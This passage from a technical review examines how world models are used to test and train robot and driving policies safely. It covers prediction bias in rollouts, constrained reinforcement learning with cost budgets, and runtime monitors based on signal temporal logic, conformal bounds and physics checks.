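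| Model | Real rate 0% | Real rate 20% | Real rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProWorld without failure data | 18.4% | 33.6% | 56.4% |
| ProWorld with failure data | 10.5% | 26.9% | 51.5% |
| DreamTrue's baseline | 8.7% | 27.1% | 54.7% |
| DreamTrue | −0.9% | 19.7% | 50.7% |

The models overestimate the worst policies most, and these are the ones a safety test most needs to catch. DreamTrue's baseline predicted completed tasks after failed grasps. Adding failure data nearly halved ProWorld's overestimate for the worst policies but raised its correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95, so most of the improvement would not have been visible from the correlation alone. DreamTrue's average bias was close to zero, but its predictions for individual combinations were still off by about 7 percentage points on average.

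A high correlation can also come from an easier test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 across six policies, each evaluated on 90 sessions. Its model, HF-WM, received the opening image and the policy's whole sequence of actions. If those actions come from a real run, they can reveal the outcome, because a robot that misses a cup often reaches for it again. With only six policies, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as about 0.85.

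In a closed-loop evaluation, the policy picks each action after seeing the frame the world model has just generated. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) points out that different world models can therefore lead the same policy to take different actions. If the model generates a false success, such as showing the cup in the gripper when it is really on the table, the policy moves on to the next step and never tries to recover.

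*PlayWorld* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.88, but also compares how the policies fail. For several policies, the predicted mix of failures broadly matched the real mix. Comparing failures is closer to what safety requires, because dropping a cup and failing to reach it both count as zero success but have different consequences. Training models to track the physical state may also help. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), adding supervision of the state raised the average correlation across four tasks from 0.60 to 0.89. The gains were largest for handling a test tube and blocks, and minimal for a Rubik's Cube, where the model had little room to improve.

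Success rates still don't measure harm done during the task, and the 20 real runs that *PlayWorld* reports for each policy would usually miss a rare accident. Staged failures, like the dummy crossings, are a more practical way to test for such harm.

### When a system corrects the action first

A planner can also propose a path that no car could follow, such as one straight through a guardrail. In *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that existing video models tend to follow such paths literally and generate melting or overlapping cars. Their system, PhyGenesis, corrects the path before generating video.

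Correcting the rollout could hide a danger from the planner. Suppose a planner proposes driving through a stalled car. If the correction steers the predicted path around the stalled car, the rollout shows a safe trip. The planner then approves its original path, and the real car crashes. If the correction instead makes the moving car hit the stalled one and stop, the rollout shows the collision, and the planner can take it into account.

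Zhou and colleagues trained PhyGenesis to produce the crash. They recorded collisions in CARLA, a driving simulator, and kept each vehicle's path up to the moment of impact $t_c$. After that, they replaced the path with one that carries on at the same velocity $v$ as if nothing were there:

$$x_{\text{input}}(t) = x(t_c) + v\,(t-t_c), \qquad t>t_c$$

The system received this impossible path as input and learned to output the motion that the simulator computed for the collision, including changes in height and tilt. In one example, the input path goes through a guardrail, and the corrected path hits it and stops. The corrected path therefore still shows the harm, at least in cases like those the system was trained on.

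The corrections are far from exact. Correction cut the average distance from the simulator's true motion from 1.78 to 0.65 when the car with the cameras was in trouble, but only from 1.05 to 0.86 when another vehicle was. Giving extra weight to the vehicles in the collision didn't help here, contrary to the reasoning behind the neutral world model. Raising that weight from 1 to 20 increased the error for other vehicles from 0.70 to 0.90.

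These distances don't show how many collisions remain after the correction. A path that just misses a guardrail can be closer to the true path on average than one that hits it but comes to rest in the wrong place. Zhou and colleagues also scored the videos on four measures from WorldModelBench: whether objects keep their shape, whether they pass through each other, and two kinds of image quality. A clean video of a near miss that should have been a crash could get full marks on all four. Their human raters chose the video with the highest visual quality, which needn't be the one with the right outcome.

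The collision-recall test would answer the question directly. Researchers could give PhyGenesis paths through obstacles, count how many corrected rollouts contain the collision, and do the same for paths that narrowly miss. Until someone does this, a planner that uses such a system should compare the proposed path with the corrected one:

$$D = \max_t \left\| x_{\text{corrected}}(t) - x_{\text{proposed}}(t) \right\|$$

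A large $D$ means that the rollout shows a different motion from the one the planner proposed. The planner can then reject the proposal, or adopt the corrected path and check it again. It shouldn't execute the original just because the corrected path looked safe.

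## Safe reinforcement learning trials with world models

An agent can crash thousands of times inside its world model without causing real damage. Researchers have therefore tried to train agents to stay within a safety limit using mostly rollouts simulated by the model. The model then generates the agent's experience and also estimates how much of the limit the agent has used. If the model fails to predict a hazard, the agent doesn't practice avoiding it and isn't penalized for running into it.

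### The learning loop

Most of these agents repeat the same steps:

1. The agent acts in its environment and records what it observes, what it does, and the rewards and costs it receives.
2. The world model trains on these records to predict the next state, the reward and the cost.
3. The current policy acts inside the model, starting from recorded states, which produces rollouts.
4. The agent estimates its total reward $\hat{J}$ and total cost $\hat{J}_C$ from the rollouts. Learned functions called critics estimate what would follow after each rollout ends.
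5. It compares $\hat{J}_C$ with the budget $d$ and updates a number $\lambda$, called the Lagrange multiplier.
6. It changes the policy to increase $\hat{J} - \lambda(\hat{J}_C - d)$, then returns to the first step.

The multiplier sets how much reward the agent must gain to justify one more unit of cost. The usual update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$$

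where $\eta$ sets the size of the change. If predicted cost is over budget, $\lambda$ rises and the policy becomes more careful. If it is under budget, $\lambda$ falls and the policy can pursue more reward.

Suppose the budget is 25 per episode, the policy's true cost is 40, and the model predicts 15. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.01$, an update based on the prediction lowers $\lambda$ to 0.40, when the true cost would have raised it to 0.65. After four more updates like this, $\lambda$ is zero and the agent trains on reward alone, although it is 15 units over budget.

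Training the world model on new real episodes can correct this error, as in the repeated cycles that Ha and Schmidhuber suggested, but only after the agent has committed the safety violations that the model failed to predict.

### Pessimism over sampled models

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) presents LAMBDA, an agent that tries to prevent the error by using several models. LAMBDA keeps an approximate probability distribution over the model's weights and draws five versions from it. It runs the same policy from the same state in each version, then uses the highest of the five cost estimates to update $\lambda$. If the estimates are 12, 15, 18, 20 and 31, their average of 19.2 is within a budget of 25, but LAMBDA uses 31 and raises $\lambda$.

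This works only if at least one sampled model predicts the hazard. If one in twenty plausible models predicts it, five random draws will all miss it about 77% of the time. LAMBDA also takes the highest of the five reward estimates, so that the agent explores actions that might turn out well.

Yarden As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI released in 2019. In these tasks, robots navigate to goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles and hazardous areas. LAMBDA received only small images from the robot's own camera. The cost limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so if each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a robot could be unsafe for 2.5% of the episode and still satisfy the constraint.

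After one or two million steps, LAMBDA was the only agent with an average cost within the limit on all six tasks. The agents without world models had trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million on the task with a four-legged robot. But LAMBDA never learned to push the box to its goal. When As and colleagues averaged over the sampled models instead of taking the highest estimates, the policies were less safe and earned less reward.

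Its total cost during training was only similar to that of the other agents. Yarden As and colleagues leave open how to satisfy the constraint while the agent is still learning.

### Vetoing actions in imagination

An agent can also use rollouts to reject actions just before it takes them, which researchers call shielding. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, built such a planner on DreamerV3. At each decision it samples about 500 sequences of 15 actions, rolls them out and scales each predicted cost up to a full episode:

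$$\hat{J}' = \frac{L}{H}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k \hat{c}_{t+k}$$

where $H$ is the 15-step horizon, $L$ the length of an episode and $\hat{c}$ the predicted cost of a step. The planner discards sequences whose $\hat{J}'$ reaches the limit and looks for high reward among the rest. It repeats the search six times around the best sequences and executes only the first action of the result.

The cost limit was 2 per episode. With $L = 1{,}000$ and no discounting, a sequence passes only if its predicted cost over the 15 steps is below 0.03, so a 5% chance of one unsafe step is enough to reject it. Huang and colleagues set the limit above zero because the cost model predicts small positive costs even in safe states, so a limit of zero might reject every sequence. If too few sequences pass, the planner uses those with the lowest predicted cost, so it always acts, even when every option looks dangerous.

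A planner that rejects unsafe action sequences also can't account for hazards beyond its planning horizon. Huang and colleagues gave a similar planner the true simulator instead of a learned model, and it still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. They attribute this to the short horizon and the lack of a critic to estimate later costs. As and colleagues saw a related problem when they paired LAMBDA's world model with a planner that rejected unsafe sequences but had no critics. The planner did considerably worse than LAMBDA's learned policy.

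One variant of SafeDreamer therefore adds a cost critic and a multiplier $\lambda$ to the planner. It updates $\lambda$ from the cost of real episodes, which avoids the error in the worked example. But $\lambda$ still multiplies a predicted cost, so if the model predicts zero cost for driving through an obstacle, no value of $\lambda$ will penalize that plan. Huang and colleagues also capped $\lambda$ at 0.1. With their settings, an episode one unit over the limit already reaches the cap, so an episode 50 units over would produce the same multiplier.

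Another variant of SafeDreamer acts without planning. It trains a policy in imagination and updates $\lambda$ from imagined cost, as in the basic loop. On five camera-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. For this comparison, Huang and colleagues reran LAMBDA with a cost limit of 2, much stricter than the 25 used in its original tests. On a simulated racetrack, the variant's cost averaged 0.43 per episode, compared with 56.36 for ordinary DreamerV3, and it earned about a fifth less reward.

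The quality of the world model mattered. When Huang and colleagues stopped training it to reconstruct images, the agent's cost no longer fell. Giving unsafe steps more weight when training the cost model seemed to help, probably because such steps are rare in the data.

### Where to set the veto

In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) tested this kind of veto with different fixed thresholds. When they counted only the predicted cost of the next three steps, predictions early in training were too optimistic because the data contained few unsafe steps. The agent learned quickly but needed a very low threshold to stay safe, which then reduced its reward. Even a threshold of 1 would allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

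Including the critic's estimate of later costs caused the opposite problem. The untrained policy was unsafe, so predicted costs started high, the veto blocked almost everything, and the agent barely explored. Higher thresholds restored exploration but sharply increased violations.

The SPOWL agent uses a moving threshold. It first rolls out action sequences proposed by its safe policy and averages their predicted reward and cost. A new plan must match or improve on both averages. Before acting, SPOWL compares the plan's first action with the policy's action in the same way, and executes the policy's action if the plan's action does worse on either measure. More than 60% of executed actions came from plans.

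The moving threshold worked better than the fixed ones, but it allows any plan that looks no more dangerous than what the policy would do, even if the policy is dangerous. The same model also predicts the danger of both the plan and the policy's actions, so a hazard that it can't represent is missing from both predictions.

Latyshev and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of optimism bias. They varied how SPOWL combines the estimates from its several cost critics during training. Using the lowest estimate made the agent underestimate costs and led to dangerous violations. Using the highest led to overestimates and worse solutions, while the average worked best. Because only the combination rule changed, this is good evidence that optimistic cost estimates cause violations.

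### Safe after training, unsafe during it

Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with SafeDreamer and five other agents on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using distance sensors instead of images. The table shows four of the tasks after 5 million steps. Training cost is the average per 1,000 steps over all of training, so it can be compared with the cost of a final episode.

| Task | SPOWL reward | SPOWL final cost | SPOWL training cost | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer final cost | SafeDreamer training cost |
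|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach goals | 26.9 | 1.5 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 16.0 |
| Same, with more obstacles | 13.7 | 4.8 | 28.0 | 5.2 | 0 | 22.1 |
| Press buttons among moving obstacles | 10.0 | 5.4 | 26.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 15.9 |
| Four-legged Doggo robot, reach goals | 19.0 | 0.3 | 28.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 26.0 |

SPOWL's final policy for the Doggo robot committed almost no violations, but training it incurred about 143,000 units of safety cost. That matters little in a simulator, but a real robot would have hit things throughout its training. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge the early violations as a limitation.

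TD-MPC2, the planning agent that SPOWL extends, has no safety constraint. It earned more reward than SPOWL on all seven tasks, and its final costs ranged from 34 to 179 per episode.

A final cost of zero does not always mean success. An agent that stands still in a safe place incurs no cost, and SafeDreamer barely moved towards its goals with the Doggo robot. On a similar task with an ant-like robot, SafeDreamer's software couldn't use episodes shorter than 16 steps, which the task sometimes produced, so its zero cost there is not evidence of how well it plans. On the first task, SafeDreamer's cost was much higher than the near-zero figures Huang and colleagues report for their own tests. The inputs and settings differed, and Latyshev and colleagues had more reason to tune their own agent.

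### Learning to drive from logs

An agent can avoid violations during training by learning only from existing data. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025) took this approach to driving in the CARLA simulator in *VLM-SAFE*. They collected data from well-trained DreamerV3 agents, then trained a world model and a policy without further driving. The policy never learns from a crash it causes, so training can't correct the world model if it is too optimistic.

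They tried to compensate with a second safety signal. A vision-language model looked at each recorded front-camera image and the car's speed, and rated the situation from 0 (a crash is imminent) to 1 (an empty road). The world model learned to predict this rating $\alpha$ along with reward and cost. When the policy learns from an action, the action's weight is

$$w = \big(\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\,\alpha\big)\,e^{\beta A}$$

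where $A$ measures how much more reward the action brings than usual in that situation, $\beta$ sets how strongly this counts, and $\epsilon$ is a small minimum. The agent therefore learns less from reward in situations that look dangerous. But the rating is the same for every action in a situation, so it can't make braking look better than accelerating. That depends on the predicted cost and its multiplier.

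The rating generally fell as the simulator's own measure of risk rose, but it was least reliable around collisions and could stay high when one was imminent or had already happened. Qu and colleagues suggest this was because the recordings contained few crashes, and some of those were rear-end collisions invisible to a front camera. They capped the rating at 0.4 for imminent or actual collisions, which corresponds to a yellow light on the scale they gave the vision-language model. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a crash capped at 0.4 would have 46% of the weight of a perfectly safe situation, compared with about 15% if its rating were 0.05. The cap also relies on the simulator's risk measure, which a real car wouldn't have.

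In each column, the table compares VLM-SAFE with whichever of four other methods did best. Cost combines collisions, short times to collision, closeness to other vehicles and leaving the lane.

| Task | VLM-SAFE cost | Lowest other cost | VLM-SAFE arrivals | Highest other arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-lane road | 18.75 | 19.52 | 20% | 59% |
| Lane merge | 2.48 | 2.53 | 26% | 15% |
| Left turn | 1.76 | 1.58 | 52% | 51% |
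| Navigation | 42.12 | 39.43 | 1% | 0% |
| Right turn | 2.78 | 2.00 | 19% | 60% |
| Roundabout | 3.65 | 4.57 | 8% | 10% |

VLM-SAFE had the highest driving score, a measure of total reward, on five of the six tasks. But its safety advantage was small on the tasks where it had one, and on right turns it had the highest cost of the five methods. Costs are also hard to compare when so few cars arrive, because an episode ends if the car leaves the road, and one that leaves early has less time to accumulate cost.

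Adding a multiplier alone didn't reliably make the agent safer. The version with a multiplier and no safety rating had a higher average cost than plain DreamerV3 on three of the six tasks, though results varied widely between runs. Adding the rating lowered the average on all six. Qu and colleagues also tripled the number of other vehicles on the four-lane road, which cut VLM-SAFE's arrival rate from 20% to 15%. They report driving scores and arrivals for that test but not cost, so the test doesn't show whether driving became more dangerous in heavy traffic.

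### Robot arms

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the loop to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its world model is a version of the video generator Wan 2.2 that takes robot actions as input. For each group of four tasks, the team trained it on 1,500 simulated recordings, half of which contained collisions. Including these collisions addresses the shortage of bad outcomes in most robot data.

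A separate network predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. A rollout's risk score is the average over its 16 riskiest steps, and the limit is 0.2. This definition is lenient because a contact that lasts three steps adds at most 3/16, or about 0.19. A robot could briefly hit an obstacle in every episode and stay within the limit, even if every prediction were perfect.

The team tested the trained policy on 16 simulated tasks with an obstacle near the target object, and on five tasks with real Franka robot arms and a box in the way. The table includes the starting policy and four of the other methods. The third column of results gives the average rate across the 16 simulated tasks.

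| Method | Simulation: completed | Simulation: completed without collision | Simulation: all episodes without collision | Real: completed | Real: completed without contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% | 20% | 10% |
| AEGIS, a geometric safety filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% | 18% | 16% |
| SafeVLA, a cost limit but no world model | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% | 40% | 36% |
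| WMPO, a world model but no cost limit | 60.6% | 44.9% | 64.4% | 52% | 18% |
| WoVR, a world model but no cost limit | 50.6% | 37.6% | 59.5% | 66% | 22% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% | 76% | 70% |

In simulation, SafeDojo completed more tasks safely than SafeVLA, mostly because it completed more tasks overall. It avoided collisions in only 1.5 percentage points more episodes, and collided in more than a quarter of all episodes. When obstacles were in new places further along the robot's path, SafeVLA collided slightly less often than SafeDojo, and their rates of safe completion were nearly equal. AEGIS had the fewest collisions in both settings, but its robot often failed to complete the task.

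The results on real robots are more impressive. SafeDojo completed 38 of 50 trials and touched the box in three of those, while WoVR completed 33 and touched it in 22 of those. The extra training beforehand used 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no recordings of real collisions. Each task had only ten trials, each with a single box, and the results don't include how often the robots hit it in failed trials.

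*SafeDojo* also shows that results can depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value. On one simulated task, the rate of safe completion was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training had only 20 to 100 policy updates, too few for the multiplier to recover from a poor starting value. The team used 0.2 and included the 58% in its main results, which probably makes the reported average slightly too high.

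### Predicted and realised violations

To tell whether an optimistic model is relaxing the constraint, researchers need both a policy's predicted cost and its actual cost. The main results for LAMBDA, SafeDreamer, SPOWL and VLM-SAFE report only the actual cost. If an agent exceeds its cost budget, these results don't show whether the model underestimated the cost or predicted it correctly but the policy failed to reduce it.

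SafeDojo comes closest. For the selected version of the policy, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget, so the multiplier was falling. SafeDojo states that this does not establish that the robot satisfies the constraint during use. The predicted cost is an average over risky steps and the collision rate is a share of episodes, so subtracting one from the other would not give the model's bias.

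The team also tested the contact predictor on held-out simulated recordings and got AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97. But AUROC measures only how well the predictor ranks steps by risk. If the predictor output half the true probability at every step, the AUROC would stay the same, but the multiplier would fall too far. Testing whether steps with a predicted risk of 10% lead to contact about 10% of the time would reveal this error.

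Average realised costs can also mislead. Huang and colleagues evaluated each agent over ten episodes. An agent with no violations in nine episodes and a cost of 20 in the other has an average cost of 2, which is SafeDreamer's limit. An agent with a cost of 2 in every episode has the same average. Reporting the worst episode and the share of episodes with any violation would distinguish these agents. Even ten episodes without a violation are weak evidence of safety, since an agent that violates the constraint in a quarter of its episodes has about a 6% chance of completing ten without a violation.

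### From the simulator to the machine

Most of these trials train and test the agent in the same simulator. In one driving experiment, Huang and colleagues trained and tested SafeDreamer on the same road, and it reached its destination in all ten tests. Such trials can show that one method controls simulated cost better than another, or that removing a component makes an agent less safe, but they can't give a collision rate for a real machine.

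A simulator also reports every violation to the agent, because it tracks the position of every object. A real robot can record only the contacts its sensors detect. If the sensors miss half of all contacts, a perfectly trained cost model will predict about half the true cost, and even a multiplier that uses recorded real costs will be too low.

*SafeDojo*'s results suggest that rankings in simulation only partly carry over to real robots. SafeDojo and SafeVLA had the highest rates of safe completion in both settings. But WoVR completed slightly fewer tasks than the starting policy in simulation and more than three times as many on the real robots. The tasks were different, so the simulator may not have caused the mismatch, but a developer who used the simulated scores to choose which methods to try on a real arm would probably have left WoVR out.

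## Detecting violations with explicit rules and physics checks

In most of the safe-learning trials, one learned model predicted both what would happen and the safety penalty for it, so a single error could make both predictions wrong. A runtime monitor, a check that runs during operation, can avoid part of this problem by applying a rule that engineers wrote separately from the model.

### From a rollout to a decision

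A rule such as "always keep more than 2 m from the vehicle ahead" applies to a distance, but a rollout may consist of video frames or a latent vector. The monitor first estimates the distance at each predicted moment. It then checks the rule against these estimates, allowing for error, and accepts or rejects the plan. After a rejection, the system can look for another plan or switch to a fallback, such as a simple controller that brakes. The fallback must also be safe, and hard braking may not be if a lorry is close behind.

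Suppose a rollout has gaps of 9, 6, 3.5 and 2.4 m at four successive steps. All of them exceed 2 m, so a yes-or-no check passes. Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, also measures how comfortably the rollout passes:

$$\varphi = G_{[1,4]}(d > 2), \qquad \rho = \min_{1\le t\le 4}(d_t - 2) = 0.4$$

Here $G$ means "always" over the steps in brackets, $d_t$ is the gap at step $t$, and the margin $\rho$ is called the robustness. The robustness is positive if the rollout satisfies the rule and negative if the rollout breaks it.

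If the predicted margin of 0.4 m could be too large by 0.7 m, the true margin could be as low as −0.3 m, which means a gap of 1.7 m instead of the required 2 m. The monitor therefore can't confirm that the plan is safe. A cautious system would reject the plan, even though the real gap may well stay above 2 m.

STL can also express more complicated rules. "Eventually", written $F$, takes the largest margin in an interval instead of the smallest. *ProbGuard* (2025) gives the example of a traffic law under which a car must start moving within 100 time units once the light is green and the way is clear. In simplified form, this is

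$$G\big((\text{green} \wedge \text{clear}) \Rightarrow F_{[0,100]}\,\text{moving}\big)$$

If a rollout covers only 50 time units and the car hasn't moved yet, the monitor can't determine whether the car will break the rule.

Margins can be hard to interpret when a rule combines different quantities. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses a rule that a robot arm must move a box no faster than 0.6 m/s when the box is within 0.9 m of a human inspector. The margin at each moment is the larger of (distance − 0.9) and (0.6 − speed), so a margin of 0.1 can mean either 10 cm or 0.1 m/s.

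### Where the error bound comes from

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, calculate the error bound with conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any predictor. It needs $k$ recorded drives that played no part in training. For each one, engineers compute how much the predictor overstated the margin:

$$R_i = \rho(\text{predicted drive}_i) - \rho(\text{real drive}_i)$$

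They sort these values from smallest to largest and choose a failure probability $\delta$ that they can tolerate. The bound $C$ is the $p$-th smallest value, where

$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

With 99 drives and $\delta = 0.05$, $p$ is 95. If the 95th smallest overestimate is 0.7 m, then $C$ is 0.7 m, as in the example. The monitor accepts a plan only if its predicted margin is greater than $C$.

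The method works because the overestimate from a new drive under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the recorded ones. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded overestimate. This holds even if the predictor is poor, but $C$ is then larger, so the monitor accepts fewer plans.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 aircraft that had to stay above a minimum altitude for the next two seconds. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 5,680 calibration flights, the bound held in 96 of 100 test flights, and no flight that the monitor accepted broke the rule.

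The 95% guarantee is an average over all situations. If 4% of drives involve a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the bound can fail in all of them and still meet its target. The guarantee means that in at most 5% of all cases, the monitor accepts a plan that then breaks the rule, but the share of accepted plans that are unsafe can be higher. If the monitor accepts only a fifth of plans, up to a quarter of those could be unsafe.

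Engineers also have to decide whether the 5% failure rate applies to each check or to a whole drive. A car that checks its plan ten times a second makes 36,000 checks in an hour, so a 5% failure rate per check would allow 1,800 failures. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter guarantee, under which the bound must hold at every moment of a drive. But to limit failures to one drive in 10,000, engineers need at least 9,999 calibration drives, because with fewer the formula gives an infinite bound.

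A single calibration can cover many rules. If every basic margin is wrong by at most 0.7 m, the smallest or largest of them is also wrong by at most 0.7 m. Hoxha and colleagues use this property to certify any rule that joins conditions from a fixed list with "and" or "or". Their monitor estimates distances from camera images, and its bounds met their target on recordings from Waymo. However, it checks rules about the past few seconds, not about a rollout. Engineers would also need to recalibrate it for frames generated by a world model, because its errors on those frames could be larger.

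### When conditions change

The ranking argument fails if new drives differ systematically from the recorded ones. Zhao and colleagues show this by adding random noise to a simulated flight path, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in the test data. The total-variation distance between the two sets of prediction errors was at most 0.142. The ordinary bound missed its target of 80% coverage.

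They fix this by using a larger recorded error as the bound. If the shift is at most $\epsilon$, the bound moves from the $1-\delta$ quantile to roughly the $1-\delta+\epsilon$ quantile. Here it moved from the 80th percentile to the 94th, and the corrected bound met the target. But if $\epsilon$ is as large as $\delta$, the bound becomes infinite and the monitor can't accept anything, so a shift of 0.05 is too large when the tolerated failure rate is 5%.

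Such a shift can look small. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a robot arm picks up a box from a random point in a 20 cm square, and the test moves the square by 1 cm in both directions. The old and new squares overlap by about 90%, so the distance between the two sets of starting points is about 0.10. The prediction errors may shift less than the starting points, which would leave the bound usable. To estimate the shift in the errors, they compared 800 trajectories from each setting. This estimate requires recordings from the new setting, which a company doesn't have when its cars are about to drive in heavy fog for the first time.

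A planner can also cause a shift by itself, because it tends to pick plans that the model overrates. A bound calibrated on plans that human drivers chose may therefore be too small for the planner's choices. Calibrating on plans that the planner selected would remove this mismatch, at least until the next software update.

*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) calibrates on whole driving sessions instead of separate moments. Neighbouring moments in a drive are so similar that counting them separately would exaggerate the amount of evidence. The method still assumes that future sessions will resemble the recorded ones. The shortage of recorded violations is another obstacle, and one reason why *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) tests its safety predictions on simulated cars and a balancing pole.

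### Formal traffic rules

*Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) applies this kind of monitoring to German traffic law, using existing formal versions of the rules for motorways and intersections. The system computes how robustly a planned path satisfies the rules and repairs the path if it breaks one. The test scenes come from drone recordings of German roads. In each scene, the researchers treat a vehicle that broke a rule as the ego vehicle.

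Repairing a path can be more useful than rejecting it, since a small change of speed may make it legal. But this system predicts its own motion with hand-written vehicle equations, so the results don't show how well the rules would work on rollouts from a learned world model, where the predicted positions may be wrong.

Engineers also have to turn legal language into geometry. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid with a forbidden centre square. The rule could apply to the cube's centre or to the whole cube, and it could apply at separate moments or along the entire path. The cube is 9 cm wide, so if only its centre counts, it can extend 4.5 cm into the forbidden square without breaking the rule. The robot's compliance rate varied drastically with the interpretation.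 Phrases in traffic law such as "a safe distance" present the same difficulty.

### Checking whether the motion is possible

Some checks need no traffic law or safety rule, because they only test whether the machine could move as predicted. Or (2026), in *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?*, combines four such conditions into what he calls a physical admissibility gate:

- **Reachability:** the machine must be able to get from each predicted state to every later one in the time available. A car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 8 metres per second squared can't be stationary half a second later, when it would still be moving at about 36 km/h.
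- **Bounded growth:** speed, acceleration and similar quantities must not change more abruptly than the motors allow.
- **Dynamics:** each predicted step must agree with a learned one-step model of what the chosen action does.
- **Flow consistency:** predicting ten steps at once must give the same result as predicting four steps and then six more.

The gate divides the error $\Delta_j$ on each condition by its permitted size $\varepsilon_j$ and takes the largest result:

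$$S = \max_j \frac{\Delta_j}{\varepsilon_j}$$

If $S$ exceeds a threshold, the gate rejects the prediction and identifies the condition responsible. For example, values of 0.3, 0.5, 1.8 and 0.2 give $S = 1.8$, which comes from the third condition.

Or tested the gate on recordings of PushT, a block-pushing task, with artificial faults such as a delayed motor or an action that didn't match the motion. The reachability and growth conditions alone had an AUROC of 0.592, close to chance. A smooth path can pass both conditions and still be the wrong result of the action. The table compares the full gate with two simpler checks based on the learned one-step model. In the replay test, each check either accepted a proposed sequence of actions or replaced it with a normal one.

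| Check | AUROC | Invalid proposals stopped | Valid proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction error | 0.982 | 89.2% | 4.7% |
| Dynamics residual, scaled by expected error | 0.972 | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Full gate | 0.957 | 87.7% | 8.5% |

The simplest check stopped slightly more invalid proposals than the full gate and blocked about half as many valid ones. If 10 in 1,000 proposals were invalid, the full gate would stop about nine of them but block about 84 valid ones. The dynamics residual check would also stop about nine but block about 25 valid ones.

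The full gate may still be useful because it identifies the kind of fault. If a predicted state is unreachable, the planner can try a slower movement. If long and short forecasts disagree, it can stop using the long ones. The gate also covers faults that a one-step check can't detect, and it caught every artificial disagreement between direct and step-by-step forecasts. Limits taken from a motor's specification would also hold even where the learned one-step model is wrong, but Or's experiment didn't test this because its limits came from the recordings.

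Robots still made about 99.8% of their normal progress in the replay test, but the test always supplied a normal sequence of actions as the fallback, whereas a real robot that rejects a plan has to find a good alternative itself. The gate also monitored only two numbers, too few to give the positions of both the pusher and the block, so it couldn't check whether the block moved correctly.

### Rules learned from incident reports

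Engineers may not be able to list every dangerous situation in advance. Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026), in *World2Rules*, learn rules for airport runways from 300 reports of incidents and from recordings of normal traffic. A language model extracts facts from each report, such as which aircraft was landing on which runway, and a vision-language model does the same for maps of normal traffic. A program then searches for logical rules that cover the incidents without covering any normal scene. It discards extracted facts that contradict the rest. One of the 15 rules it learned is

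$$\text{crosses}(A,R) \wedge \text{lands}(B,R) \Rightarrow \text{unsafe}(A,B)$$

This classifies two aircraft as being in danger if one crosses a runway on which the other is landing.

On 38 test scenarios, the rules identified 39 of 44 dangerous pairs and raised no false alarms on 44 safe ones. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 94.0%, compared with 70.4% for rules that GPT-4o wrote directly from the reports. Rules learned from only ten reports found 16 of the 44 dangerous pairs.

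These are good results, but the researchers entered the facts for the test scenarios by hand, so the test leaves out perception errors. With only 44 safe examples, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%, which would be far too high for a busy airport. The rules also ignore time, so the system can give the same result for an aircraft that crosses a runway 30 seconds before a landing and one that crosses 3 seconds before it.

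The final step is a more serious problem for safety. It removes any rule that covers less than a fifth as many incidents as the best-supported rule. This gets rid of rules based on extraction errors, but it would also remove a correct rule about a rare kind of accident. The discarded rules are short enough for a safety expert to review.

A monitor could apply such rules to each step of a world model's rollout, provided the rollout shows which aircraft is on which runway.

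### Latent states with physical meaning

A monitor can't apply a rule about distance to a latent vector with no known relation to distance. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* that designers should give parts of the latent state a physical meaning from the start. Ordinary training tends to spread a quantity such as a car's position over many numbers, each of which also encodes other things. Even if engineers prove that such a vector stays within certain limits, they still don't know where the car will be.

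Peper and colleagues suggest using separate parts of the state for the car's own motion, its interactions with other road users, and everything else. They would train these parts with exact measurements where available and with rougher information, such as a range of possible positions, where not. They also want the state to change in a predictable way when the scene does:

$$\text{enc}(f(x)) = g(\text{enc}(x))$$

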